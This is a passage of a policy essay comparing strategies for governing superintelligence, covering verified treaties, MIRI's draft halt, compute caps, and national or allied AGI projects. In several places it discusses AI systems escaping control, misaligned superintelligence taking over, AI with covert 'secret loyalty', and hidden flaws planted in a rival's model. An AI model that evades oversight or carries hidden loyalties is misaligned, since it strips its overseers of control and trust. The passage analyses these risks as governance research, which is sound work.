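Ngo does not reject a verified treaty, but he thinks one would be more robust if each country already had its own rules. He also thinks governments could use a deal imposed from the top to gather power at home. Kokotajlo now partly agrees. He told 80,000 Hours that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. He still wants inspection afterwards, with good reason, because domestic fear may slow both countries by different amounts. If Ngo is right about the politics, inspection will cost little and rarely find anything, but it is essential if he is wrong. Inspection may also have political drawbacks beyond the cost of the equipment. Wan and colleagues found in their history of arms control that verified agreements tend to need some initial trust, whereas Alexander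 describes Plan A as a deal for countries that have none.

The last objection concerns speed. Ngo observes that AI has improved enormously on tests but changed the world much less than people would once have predicted from the scores. He expects the AI industry to gain power gradually, until control over AI in 10–20 years matters about as much as control over the American or Chinese military does now. On that view, a decade-long emergency treaty addresses the wrong problem. Kokotajlo replied that he had not accepted the idea of a sudden takeoff uncritically. He said AI companies' revenue had grown faster than he predicted and AI systems were already speeding up AI research, which he considers their most important effect. Both may be right about the evidence, since the treaty is aimed at AI's effect on its own development, which AI could transform years before it transforms hospitals or courts.

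### Who decides that somebody has cheated?

Inspection produces evidence, and people then have to judge it. Suppose that there is a 5% chance that China is running a hidden project, that intelligence services would notice a real one 70% of the time, and that they would raise a false alarm 5% of the time when there was none. After an alarm, the chance that the project exists is

(0.05 × 0.70) / (0.05 × 0.70 + 0.95 × 0.05),

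or about 42%. The numbers are invented, but the difficulty is real. A president would have to decide whether to abandon the deal on evidence that was more likely wrong than right, and advisers who had always disliked the deal would be among those interpreting it. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq over weapons programmes that turned out not to exist. Officials can fail in the other direction too, by ignoring a real violation because they have staked their careers on the agreement.

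*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no actual procedures for making decisions and is therefore only half a deal. The plan explains at length how governments would make all use of compute visible, but the two countries would also have to agree on when to raise the ceiling, how to measure a model against it, and what to do if only one side thinks a model is safe. Requiring both governments to consent before either proceeds would be simple and would favour caution, but it would let either one hold up medical and economic benefits to extract a concession on something else. The plan's response to an open breach is a threat to destroy the data centres built since the deal, which is useful only if officials can first agree that a breach has occurred.

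The deal also requires a lot of surveillance, though in its early years most of this falls on companies. Inspectors would watch chip factories and data centres, and the public could read the records of training. Customers' conversations are meant to stay private, but the random checks on inference would include some of them, so their privacy would depend on the sealed room where inspectors rerun the calculations. Later the monitoring would spread. Alexander describes countries restricting AI-dependent growth to special economic zones that all parties could inspect, partly to stop anyone from turning new medical technology into biological weapons. If better algorithms eventually let small computers train dangerous systems, governments would have to inspect universities and offices too, or accept that the deal no longer stops everyone.

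### How far the two governments have gone

The United States and China took a small first step in September 2026. After a summit between President Trump and President Xi, the United States announced on 25 September that the two governments would set up a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China's statement the next day used a plainer name, the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, 2026).

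A channel for incidents would be useful under almost any later agreement. If American analysts saw something suspicious near a dam, they could ask about it before anyone made a threat, and a government whose AI agents had escaped could tell the other that an attack by them was not deliberate. But talking about incidents is a much smaller step than declaring compute, which is the first thing Plan A requires. Within days of the summit, Trump also said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue* (2026).

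Some preparation can go ahead without a treaty. Harack argues that research now would make verification less expensive and ease the security worries that lead governments to refuse it. Kokotajlo wants hardware engineers to start building monitoring devices, including kits that would restrict existing data centres to inference. If the equipment already worked when a frightening accident made an agreement politically possible, the two governments could begin inspections without waiting a year or two for someone to invent it.

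## Would a worldwide halt work better than a slowdown?

Plan A slows AI down without stopping it for long. A worldwide halt would keep AI near its present abilities until researchers knew how to make superintelligence safe. This would delay most of the economic growth and medical advances that stronger AI might bring, but nobody would have to rely on AI systems as capable as top human experts while alignment was still unsolved. MIRI is the best-known advocate of a halt.

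### From the 2022 list to a draft treaty

In March 2023, nine months after he published his list, Yudkowsky called in Time magazine for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. States would cap the computing power anyone could use to train an AI, and lower the cap as algorithms became more efficient. He thought countries in the agreement should be willing to use airstrikes to destroy any large GPU cluster built by a country outside it.

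MIRI began to move from technical research towards policy and communications in the middle of that year, according to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda by its Technical Governance Team. The agenda distinguishes an *Off Switch*, the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure needed to stop AI development on demand, from a *Halt*, the decision to use it. Someone could therefore support building the Off Switch without seeing a need for a halt today. The Halt would last, possibly for decades, until the field had justified confidence that development could resume without catastrophe.

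The agenda also rates four possible futures by their dangers. It rates the halt as low risk for loss of control of AI, misuse and war, and medium risk for locking in a bad regime. The halt is the only one of the four rated low for loss of control. These ratings are the judgement of a team that favours a halt, though the team also lists as a drawback that a halt is "not a complete strategy". Someone would still have to solve alignment in the time a halt provides.

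In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction. That November, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), also at MIRI, drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They argue that even a 10% chance of extinction, much lower than the book suggests, would justify such a treaty, because the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

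The 2022 list concluded that the first actors with AGI must use it to stop everyone else, but Yudkowsky had allowed an exception for a simultaneous worldwide halt in hardware and software. MIRI is now trying to bring about that halt through a treaty. Its technical pessimism is unchanged, and Scher and colleagues still think developers are not on track to solve alignment before superintelligence arrives. They also agree with Yudkowsky's 2022 view that the political will for a halt is missing, but they think people can change that. They suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, and having a full treaty text ready for when leaders want one.

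The halt also avoids the most dangerous step in a pivotal act, because it doesn't require a powerful AI. It therefore does better than Plan A on the test of safe means.

### What the draft agreement requires

The United States and China would lead the agreement from an Executive Council, which other powerful states could join later. Scher and colleagues at MIRI think an American pause alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a pact between the two countries perhaps a couple of years before someone else did. But Scott Alexander thinks no third country could do much with AI on its own. If MIRI is right, the two governments can't treat other countries' participation as optional.

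The first set of rules limits training. The draft measures a training run in FLOP, the number of elementary arithmetic operations it takes.

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No restriction |

The upper limit is low enough that developers could not have trained DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, or OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10^24. The limit is cautious because nobody knows how large a training run has to be before the result is dangerous. People could keep using existing models.

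The second set of rules covers chips. Intelligence agencies and police would find existing AI chips and move them to monitored sites, while inspectors would track new ones from the factory. Outside those sites, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their rated speed, 16 H100s would need about two weeks to reach the lower threshold and four years to reach the upper one. An owner could therefore evade the approval rule quite easily but would struggle to break the main ban.

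The draft also forbids research that leads towards superintelligence or would make the agreement impossible to verify. It allows specialised systems such as self-driving cars. The authors estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the forbidden work, few enough for governments to monitor through interviews, whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence gathering. Medium-sized training runs could use only approved methods, so if inspectors found a new algorithm in one, that would be evidence of illegal research.

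Countries that stay outside MIRI's treaty would face export controls on chips and chip-making equipment, then sanctions and visa bans. If these failed, members could use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" their AI work. This is vaguer than Yudkowsky's call for airstrikes, but it would have to include something similar to stop a state that ignores sanctions. Yudkowsky's question to Critch about violence against countries that refuse to submit therefore applies to the treaty too. The treaty also has a problem with the test of consent, because two governments would write rules for countries that had no vote on them.

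Scher and colleagues admit several drawbacks. The world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and industry and financial markets would lose money. Governments could also abuse the power to monitor training and track researchers. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog found even Plan A's monitoring of computing at least as frightening as superintelligence. The MIRI team answers that without an agreement, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. This is a fair reply to anyone who expects alignment to succeed. But those few people would rule only if the superintelligence obeyed them, which MIRI doubts. So on MIRI's own view, a treaty would reduce the danger of extinction but carry more danger of tyranny than having no treaty.

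Alexander objects more broadly. In Astral Codex Ten he calls deliberately preventing technological progress "historically one of the worst possible bets", because a little causes avoidable poverty and death and a lot can trap a civilisation in pessimism. He doesn't think this rules out stopping a catastrophic technology, but he sees it as a reason to prefer Plan A if that plan is safe enough, and he hopes for a cure for cancer by 2035 under it.

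The draft also leaves the chips intact so that people can keep using today's models. A government that broke the agreement with 100,000 H100s running at half speed could complete a training run 500 times larger than the upper limit in about four months. The draft acknowledges that this might leave too little time to intervene, and that destroying the chips and their supply chain might extend that time to a decade or more. It accepts the risk on the view that a milder agreement is more likely to be adopted, and relies on inspection and the will to enforce it.

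ControlAI, a campaign group, published a comparable plan, *A Narrow Path*, in 2024. It aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years, starting with national laws, then adding international institutions to keep rivalry from undoing those laws, and only then developing powerful AI under human control. MIRI's draft sets no fixed period and gives the two leading powers a larger role from the start. Twenty years is easier to explain to voters than "until it is safe", but alignment researchers may need longer.

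### Is it enough to limit chips?

A cap on training compute limits what AI can do only while the same amount of compute produces the same ability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds every year. A single invention can speed this up. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold, which is nearly two years of ordinary progress at once. A different approach to AI might need so little compute that counting chips would achieve nothing.

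Suppose that with today's methods a dangerous system would take 10^27 FLOP to train (nobody knows the real figure). Sixteen H100s running at half speed for a year could do about one four-thousandth of that computation. The more governments slow research into better algorithms, the longer those algorithms will take to close the gap.

| Pace of algorithmic progress | Compute needed after 10 years | Years until 16 H100s suffice |
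|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1/59,000 of today's | 7.5 |
| Half as fast | 1/243 | 15 |
| A tenth as fast | 1/3 | 75 |

In the first row, a halt that restricts only chips fails within a decade unless inspectors start searching for smaller and smaller computers. Scher and colleagues think it would be wrong to monitor consumer computers even if governments could, so they want to restrict research, though they agree this is normally a bad idea.

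The rates of algorithmic progress in the table may depend on how many chips researchers have. In the comments under the AI Futures Project's launch post for *AI 2040*, one reader guessed, without giving a source, that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. If that is roughly right, taking away large clusters would by itself bring research close to the last row. The steady threefold rate also comes from a period when researchers had more compute to experiment with every year.

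Another commenter criticized Plan A for requiring companies to publish their training research. If researchers can talk freely, the commenter argued, somebody will probably find and publish an algorithm that makes superhuman AI possible on modest hardware. The commenter wanted to restrict advanced AI knowledge to people with a security clearance, make spreading it a serious crime, and keep American and Chinese officials constantly present in each other's laboratories. The United States has restricted knowledge about radar and nuclear weapons in similar ways since the Second World War. The commenter attributed most technical progress in the past 200 years to people giving their insights away, as Google did when it published the transformer, which made OpenAI's and Anthropic's later success possible. Preventing such sharing would slow the field drastically, which the commenter considered the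 main benefit.

Nuclear secrecy is only a partly encouraging precedent. It probably delayed the spread of the bomb, but nine countries now have it, even though building it took rare materials and large factories as well as knowledge. Secrecy would probably be less effective for an algorithm, which can be copied onto a memory stick.

Plan A is also meant to slow algorithmic progress. It relies partly on publication, since companies have less reason to pay for discoveries that they must share with competitors. But the freedom to publish also attracts good researchers, and Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the plan, conceded on a podcast that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation. Kokotajlo opposed a ban on communication, arguing that restricting speech is generally harmful and that a ban would damage public reasoning about AI, leaving outsiders unable to judge a company's argument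 that its model is safe. He was open to a stricter rule if the political will appeared and someone found a way to limit the damage.

The critic replied that safety arguments matter only if companies keep building models, and wanted the companies to stop. A halt would answer Kokotajlo's point while it lasts. But Scher and colleagues would lift it only once there is an established consensus that alignment methods work, and such a consensus is worth little if most experts aren't allowed to see the evidence. Much alignment research also requires knowing how advanced systems learn, so regulators would have to decide, paper by paper, which results are too dangerous to share.

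The researcher Lukas Finnveden asked the critic what would keep such a deal stable once both governments had an algorithm so efficient that either could secretly run many superintelligences. Each government would have to fear misalignment so much that it refused to run the algorithm even while suspecting that the other was running it. A government could fear misalignment much less and still join a deal in which both sides verifiably stop. The critic didn't claim to have a solution, and thought it would be better for only two governments to have the algorithm than for everyone to have it, but even then put the probability of human extinction within three years at 95%. Keeping the algorithm secret after its discovery therefore helps very little, so a ban has to prevent the discovery. MIRI's draft at least aims to do this, whereas supervised secret research might produce the algorithm and so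 end the deal.

### Plan S and the chip factories

*AI 2040* includes a halt among its alternatives, as Plan S, in which frontier research stops worldwide by 2030. Data centres keep running existing models, but nobody may train a new frontier model or improve the algorithms, and each country's auditors work inside the other's projects. Computer scientists come to regard such research much as biologists regard human cloning. The scenario assumes that progress slows at least tenfold, which corresponds to the last row of the table above.

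Kokotajlo wrote Plan S in less detail than Plan A and left its ending open. In the comments, the AI Futures Project called it a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A". It is simpler than Plan A and gives officials fewer chances to make a mistake. The main objection is that the deal would probably break down, plausibly within a decade. The race would then resume with little new safety research from AI systems, because no stronger systems would have been built to do it. If the deal survived, governments would still need a way to restart development, and the AI Futures Project suspects that the restart would look much like Plan A.

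A commenter proposed that China, the United States and its allies make the collapse of a halt less dangerous by scrapping a large share of their GPUs, the advanced chip factories, and the machines that print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. They would also disperse the teams who know how to build these things. If the deal then failed, the commenter expected that rebuilding the supply chain and training leading models again would take 10–20 years, which would leave time to negotiate another deal.

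China's attempt to build its own extreme ultraviolet machine gives some idea of how long rebuilding could take. According to another reader, who cited press reports, China has been trying since about 2019. A team that included former engineers of ASML, the Dutch maker of these machines, finished a prototype in 2025, but it had not produced a working chip, which the government aimed to achieve by 2028. That would be about nine years, slightly less than the earlier commenter's range. China could draw on experienced people and existing suppliers, but it also faced export controls, which a country rebuilding after a failed deal might not.

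The proposal rests on doubt that regulators could do much to slow algorithmic progress. The commenter imagined an Indian company publishing a vague paper about a training method that makes its model subtly smarter. Academics complain to an American agency with 200 staff, some of whom joined because of environmental concerns about data centres. By the time the agency has spoken to its Indian counterpart, European and American companies have copied the method, and no president wants a diplomatic crisis over it. The commenter thought such rules could slow algorithmic progress by a factor of two at most, and trusted governments far more to control factories, which are large and fixed in place.

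The Project replied that a hidden project with, say, 100,000 GPUs would be far behind the open ones under Plan A, but might lead the world if everyone else had scrapped theirs. It could improve its algorithms ten- or a hundredfold during the 2030s and be a few years from automating AI research by 2040, while negotiators were still arguing about how to restart. The commenter thought spies would find such a project more than 70% of the time, and other states would bomb it. A superintelligence would also have few robots and data centres to take over, so its owners would need to build up an industry that everyone could see. This last point holds unless the AI can do a lot with very little equipment, as Yudkowsky thinks it could.

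A milder version would leave existing chips alone and restrict the supply of new ones. A staff member at Lightcone, the organisation that runs LessWrong, calls this "Plan A\*" and thinks that in many cases it would buy 15–30 years by itself. Like Davidson's proposal, it lets algorithms improve while chips stay scarce, so if the deal failed, there would be less hardware to race with. It also doesn't require censoring research. But anyone who found a much more efficient algorithm could immediately run it on the existing chips, so the plan depends heavily on the 90% guess being roughly right.

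### What would people do with the time?

Scher and colleagues would lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had a record of solving problems over several years, experts agreed that the methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls against misuse were in place. A single, globally monitored project might then proceed. They think a five-year pause could reduce the risk substantially but might be too short. They think an AI system able to solve alignment may be too dangerous to build, so they refuse to count on AI systems to do the research, which makes the halt long.

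Some supporters of a halt therefore want to use it to make people more intelligent. A commenter under the launch post argued that this answers the complaint that nobody knows what to do with a longer pause. The commenter wrote that nobody should make an irreversible decision while drunk or tired, and that humanity may be in a similar state compared with what it could become. They were imagining a population-wide rise of three standard deviations, or about 45 IQ points, which would give the average person a score that only about one person in 700 reaches today.

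The methods are unproven. One proposal was to edit genes in adult brains, but its co-author wrote in the same thread that he now considers it far too optimistic without breakthroughs in editing and in delivering the edits. He thinks editing embryos is much more likely to work, probably within a couple of decades. Another participant expected embryo editing to add at least two standard deviations in the first generation. Implants that connect brains to computers had less support.

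Kokotajlo doubts that any of this would arrive in time. He thinks it is almost impossible to raise the whole world's intelligence by three standard deviations in less than 30 years, and very unlikely even in 60. Many people would find the idea abhorrent until they had seen the first enhanced children grow up, so widespread adoption would take at least two generations. He is also unsure that it would help. Many people at Anthropic and OpenAI are already very intelligent, and enhanced researchers might simply race faster. Better public debate, reliable lie detectors or a rule that developers must prove their systems safe might prepare the world just as well.

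A smaller programme would be quicker, since a few thousand gifted alignment researchers might be enough. But if embryo editing takes 20 years to develop and the children need another 25 to become researchers, the halt has to last 45 years. An agreement with a 1% chance of breaking down each year has about a 64% chance of lasting that long. At 5% a year, the chance falls to about 10%. The commenter who wanted to dismantle the chip industry is more hopeful, because another deal could follow a failed one and because the great powers of 2126 might be as friendly as France and Germany are now. Europe's last hundred years show that such a change is possible, but they also included the Second World War.

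## Can a national project get far enough ahead to make the world safe?

Supporters of a national project want one trustworthy government to build superintelligence first, whereas a halt would keep everyone from building it. That government would bring together its country's AI researchers, chips and security services to get well ahead of its rivals. It would use part of that lead to work on alignment, then use its superintelligence to set terms for everyone else.

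Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI, made the best-known case for a national project in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. In *IV. The Project*, he predicts that the US government will take charge of AGI by 2027 or 2028 and that superintelligence will exist by 2030. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach calls this takeover the largest peacetime nationalisation in American history. Aschenbrenner thinks outright nationalisation is possible but expects something closer to the government's relationship with Boeing. The leading companies would merge their efforts more or less voluntarily, a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would pay for chips and power.

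Aschenbrenner argues that companies can't do this alone. A chief executive who controlled a superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government, which he compares to letting Elon Musk command the nuclear arsenal. Private security can't keep out a determined state's spies. Companies that fear each other can't easily slow down for safety, whereas a single project could decide to delay a training run by three months. He thinks ordinary regulation would be too slow for an intelligence explosion, in which the situation might change every week.

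Aschenbrenner expects the US government to act late and then very fast, as it did over COVID-19 in March 2020. The atomic bomb project began the same way. After Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi received only $6,000 for his research, and the full effort did not start until December 1941. Aschenbrenner argues that if the government is going to step in anyway, it should do so early, because securing the laboratories will take a couple of years.

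### Is there a lead to spend?

In "The Free World Must Prevail," a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner wants the United States to lead China by about two years. With a lead of only two months, he thinks, the United States would race through the intelligence explosion for fear of China and have no time for safety. He illustrates the military value of a lead with the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with technology 20–30 years ahead of Iraq's won the ground war in 100 hours, losing 31 tanks and destroying more than 3,000. He believes a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because AI systems would do decades of military research in that time.

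Estimates from 2026 put the American lead over China at four months to a year. The project would have to at least double that lead to reach two years before it could use some of it up on the scale Aschenbrenner envisioned. In 2024 he already thought China could build power stations faster than the United States and make adequate chips at two to three times the American cost. He expected the American advantage to come mostly from better algorithms, which China could steal.

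Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a company that works on AI and national security, examined this weakness in detail. For Harris and Harris (2025), in *America’s Superintelligence Project*, the aim was to work out how a government-backed project could succeed, and they interviewed more than 100 specialists over a year. They conclude that the United States has no real lead until it secures its laboratories. Their main findings were:

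- *Sabotage.* Former special forces soldiers toured an AI data centre in November 2024. They identified an attack costing $20,000–30,000 that could put a $2 billion facility out of action for at least six months.
- *Foreign parts.* Most transformer substations contain Chinese components that could hide a means of sabotage. One Taiwanese company makes about 70% of the small chips that supervise servers, which keep running even when the server is off.
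- *Insiders.* The Chinese government puts pressure on researchers abroad through their relatives in China. But a project that excluded everyone with such relatives would lose many of its best people.
- *Ideas.* Researchers said that a ten-minute conversation could convey an insight that makes training ten times more efficient.

Some of this is easy to fix. Protection against the cheap attack would cost a few hundred thousand dollars. But several teams have tentatively concluded that engineers could not bring an existing data centre up to the necessary standard. The project would need new buildings, which take years to build, and it would use so much electricity that China would know about it from the start.

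Many of these claims come from unnamed people, and the published version blacks out the technical details, so outsiders can't check how severe the problems are. Anthropic's security repairs in 2026 support the general picture but also suggest that a company can improve its security a good deal without merging with its competitors.

Unlike slow progress, theft can erase almost all of a lead without the government knowing. If a project has a two-year lead and an even chance of having its secrets stolen, it is equally likely to have the full two years or almost no lead. The government could spend 18 months on careful alignment research while a rival used a stolen copy of its model to race ahead.

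### A pivotal act by a state

Aschenbrenner wants the United States to use its superintelligence to stop Russia, North Korea, Iran and terrorist groups from using theirs to hold the world hostage, and to shut down any AI that escapes from a careless project. Harris and Harris want "AI-powered denial capabilities" that would let the country stabilise the international situation, but they redact the explanation of what these would do. If this worked, nobody could build a lethal AI against American wishes, which would make it a pivotal act in Yudkowsky's sense, carried out by a state through many operations.

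A state has some advantages over a company. Its courts, elections and civilian-controlled army give its own citizens at least some say. But the AI still has to be powerful, and its alignment still has to work on the first critical try, so the technical problem is the same as before. Harris and Harris asked 12 current or former researchers at leading laboratories about the chance of losing control of a superintelligence, and typical answers ran from 10% to 80%.

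They therefore recommend that the project build the narrowest tools that would give the United States a lasting advantage, and wait to build broad superintelligence until researchers can control it. They are in effect looking for a weak pivotal act, which Yudkowsky says does not exist. The public can't judge whether they have found one, because the relevant passage is also blacked out.

How the United States would use its advantage matters as much as how it gained it. Supporters suggest three possible outcomes in their writings, each with different dangers.

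#### A bargain from strength

Aschenbrenner would prefer the race to end in a deal. Once the United States was clearly going to win, it would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept safety rules and give up its own project. His model is the nuclear non-proliferation system, in which countries without the bomb got help with nuclear power in exchange for agreeing not to build one.

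He doubts that the two countries could agree on a treaty any earlier. The arms agreements of the 1980s were stable, he argues, because each side kept thousands of warheads and gained little by secretly building a few more. If every country had almost none, one that cheated and built a handful would dominate the rest, and he thinks a few months' lead in AI could bring the same dominance. This is a serious objection to Plan A, but the answer given there still applies, which is that a project small enough to hide would also be much slower than the open ones.

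The United States would offer China the bargain just as China realised it was about to lose, which is also when China would have the strongest reason to attack American data centres. Aschenbrenner acknowledges the temptation to strike first and hopes the offer will reduce it. But Chinese leaders would have to trust a country that might soon be able to disable their nuclear weapons and break its promise with little risk.

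The nuclear precedent is discouraging. In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, it offered to put atomic weapons under international control if other countries accepted inspections. The Soviet Union refused and tested its own bomb three years later. A superintelligence might be far more intimidating than a few atomic bombs, but that would also make the promise of non-interference harder to believe.

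#### Sabotage

The AI Futures Project's Plan B relies on sabotage to make the American lead last longer. Suppose the American project stops at *g* months ahead, and sabotage slows China to a fraction *f* of its normal speed. China then needs

*g* / *f*

months to catch up. To stretch an eight-month lead to two years, the United States would have to cut Chinese progress to a third of its normal speed and keep it there. If the lead was only four months, it would have to cut it to a sixth.

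Harris and Harris similarly think a project needs to delay China actively from the start, because nobody knows how long it will take to make superintelligence controllable. They think even defence requires this, since specialists told them that no fortress can protect a project without a team that also operates against its enemies. They add that better intelligence about Chinese AI progress might let the United States decide against building superintelligence if it seems uncontrollable, a choice it does not have now.

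The cheap attack on a $2 billion data centre makes Plan B look feasible, but China could use such attacks too. The United States might be more exposed, since its data centres depend on Chinese parts. Sabotage could also make AI itself more dangerous. Harris and Harris warn that planting a hidden flaw in a rival's model might cause the rival to lose control of it. They accept the risk of escalation on the grounds that building a superintelligence would provoke China anyway, whoever builds it. That is a fair point against an open race, but Plan A and a halt would avoid both provocations. (Others hope the mere threat of such attacks would hold both countries back.)

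#### Permanent dominance

The United States could also keep its advantage. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could find hidden nuclear submarines and send swarms of mouse-sized drones to disable an enemy's missiles. Harris and Harris write of a "decisive – possibly permanent" advantage. All three want a lead so large that only American restraint would prevent world conquest, though none of them calls for conquest. Christiano objects to a decisive strategic advantage for this reason.

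The danger applies to Americans too. Aschenbrenner warns that a dictator with robot soldiers and police would never have to fear a coup or a popular uprising. In the United States, he relies on institutions that have lasted for centuries, including generals who refuse illegal orders, but robot soldiers would weaken that check in any country. Harris and Harris worry more about this and think a political appointee in charge of the project might hold more power than any leader in history. They would protect whistleblowers, let the oversight team talk directly to researchers, and require several officials to approve major decisions. Aschenbrenner suggests that the Senate confirm the project's leaders.

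### The objections to racing for a lead

MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* includes a "US National Project" among its four futures and rates it high risk for loss of control, war and locking in a bad regime. It rates the risk of misuse as low, because one guarded project could keep its models away from terrorists. The agenda lists seven things the project would have to do:

1. stay ahead of other countries;
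2. keep dangerous AI from terrorists;
3. avoid war;
4. overcome any technical limits on progress;
5. avoid building a misaligned AI;
6. turn better AI into a decisive advantage;
7. prevent anyone from using the project to seize power.

If each of the seven had an independent 90% chance of success, the project would have a 48% chance of achieving them all. At 80% each, the chance would be 21%. In reality the chances are linked, since a longer lead would help with several at once. But some of the seven also conflict, because a larger advantage over China gives China more reason to go to war and gives someone at home more to seize.

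*Against Aschenbrenner* objects that describing AI as a contest for national survival makes that contest more likely, even though Aschenbrenner presents his essays as mostly a forecast. It draws on work by Nathan Sears, who argued in 2023 that countries failed to remove the great dangers of the twentieth century because they treated them as threats to the nation rather than to humanity. Five months after Aschenbrenner's essays appeared, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AGI. That doesn't show that he caused the recommendation, and governments would be unlikely to overlook a decisive weapon even without his essays. But China's leaders can read such recommendations, so the plan may provoke them before the project exists.

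### One project or several?

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar guess that merging Western countries' AGI projects would do more harm than good. They are very uncertain, though, and think supporters of a merger should be too.

Merging Western AI companies into one project would end the race between them. Davidson and Hadshar think regulation could achieve much of this without a merger, and that competition helps safety in some ways, since companies examine each other's systems and want to look responsible. The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling chips would speed up the American project, but bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas would slow it down. China might also merge its own companies in response.

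Merging American AI companies could shorten their lead over China if China did the same. If four American companies with equal compute merged, the combined project would go about 2.6 times as fast as one company, by the AI Futures Project's estimate of how compute speeds up an intelligence explosion. If China started eight months behind and kept to its old pace, it would be about 28 months behind after a year, which is more than Aschenbrenner asks for. But if China also merged four equal companies, both sides would go 2.6 times as fast, and the original eight-month lead could shrink to about three months. These numbers are illustrative and leave out bureaucracy. A government that had justified the project as a race against China might also find it politically hard to stop and use whatever lead it had.

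A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more help from the government, but it would also attract earlier and more determined attacks. Davidson and Hadshar think a merger would probably stop weaker thieves, such as terrorists, from stealing AI. They are less sure it would stop China, which has the skill and a strong motive.

They are most worried about concentration of power. With several projects, experts at each might notice if another had built an AI with a *secret loyalty*, which covertly serves one person or group. Competing companies also have to sell good AI to the public to survive, so ordinary people share in its power. The leaders of a single project could promise to share that power, then break the promise without losing customers to a rival. Kokotajlo similarly said in his interview with 80,000 Hours that it would be terrible for a few chief executives or one president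 to control giant armies of AI geniuses, and he wants other companies and countries to catch up.

Aschenbrenner replies that private AI companies also concentrate power, in people nobody elected. He argues that countries restrain their governments through laws and a single chain of command, not by giving every company its own nuclear weapons. Supporters of a national project can add that each extra project is another chance for somebody to build a misaligned AI. This reply is strong if the alternative is several unregulated companies, but weaker if the companies are regulated, as Davidson and Hadshar prefer.

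The two sides also disagree about alignment. Davidson and Hadshar put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, so they give more weight to the risk of tyranny. Someone who thinks that chance is much higher might accept more concentrated power to get fewer projects and a longer pause. But a two-year lead wouldn't be enough if alignment took ten years. The case for a national project is strongest if alignment would take more than a few months but no more than about two years, and if China would race whatever the United States did.

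Some designs fall between one project and several. A central body could train the basic models and test their safety, then let many companies adapt them and sell access. The government could also require the leading company to sell models to other developers, with those models trained on a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. Either arrangement would limit how far ahead one group could get. Davidson and Hadshar also reject Aschenbrenner's claim that a merger is inevitable, because a government can work closely with several contractors, and AGI might earn enough to support more than one developer.

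### Sharing the project with allies

A multinational project is meant to keep the lead while gaining wider consent. Aschenbrenner suggests that an inner group of democracies, including Britain, Japan and South Korea, build superintelligence together. His precedent is the Quebec Agreement of 1943, under which Britain and the United States pooled their work on the atomic bomb and agreed not to use it without each other's consent. Other countries would receive some of the benefits if they agreed not to build their own superintelligence.

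The agreement also shows the risk of adding partners. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who joined the American project with the British team, gave its secrets to the Soviet Union.

Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores how a larger collaboration between governments might work. One possible model is CERN, the European physics laboratory whose members share the costs and publish the results. Publishing would suit safety research but give away any lead that depends on secret algorithms. Another model, which Hadshar discussed in an interview with Forethought, is Intelsat, an organisation that governments founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. Under this model, AGI would be treated as commercial infrastructure that countries could invest in and expect a return from.

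Intelsat allocated votes by each country's share of the investment, so the United States at first held a majority. In an AGI project modeled on Intelsat, the voting rules would largely determine how much the United States needed other countries' consent. If it held 52% of the votes and a simple majority decided everything, its allies could object but not block it. If training a superintelligence required two-thirds of the votes, the United States could still veto any plan, but it would need partners with about another 15% to go ahead. American leaders might accept that limit in return for money, talent and control of the whole chip supply chain.

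The philosopher William MacAskill drafted a treaty in plain English for Forethought. He tentatively considers an international project feasible and desirable, though he expects the details of his draft to be wrong. If China stayed outside even a well-designed coalition, its leaders might see little difference between an American superintelligence and an allied one. A coalition therefore helps more with concerns about consent and concentration of power than with the risk of provoking China.

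### What the United States is doing

By the end of November 2026, the US government had not announced a project of this kind, and the leading companies remained separate competitors. The White House accord of September is voluntary and does not pool their chips or researchers, though officials have delayed some models.

This is closer government involvement than in 2024, but far from a single chain of command. The lack of one doesn't yet refute Aschenbrenner, who expected the project to start between late 2026 and 2028. But if Harris and Harris are right that secure data centres take years to build and that existing ones can't be adapted, a government that waits for a crisis in 2028 would have to start the project in data centres it can't secure.

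## Can the threat to destroy computing power hold rivals back?

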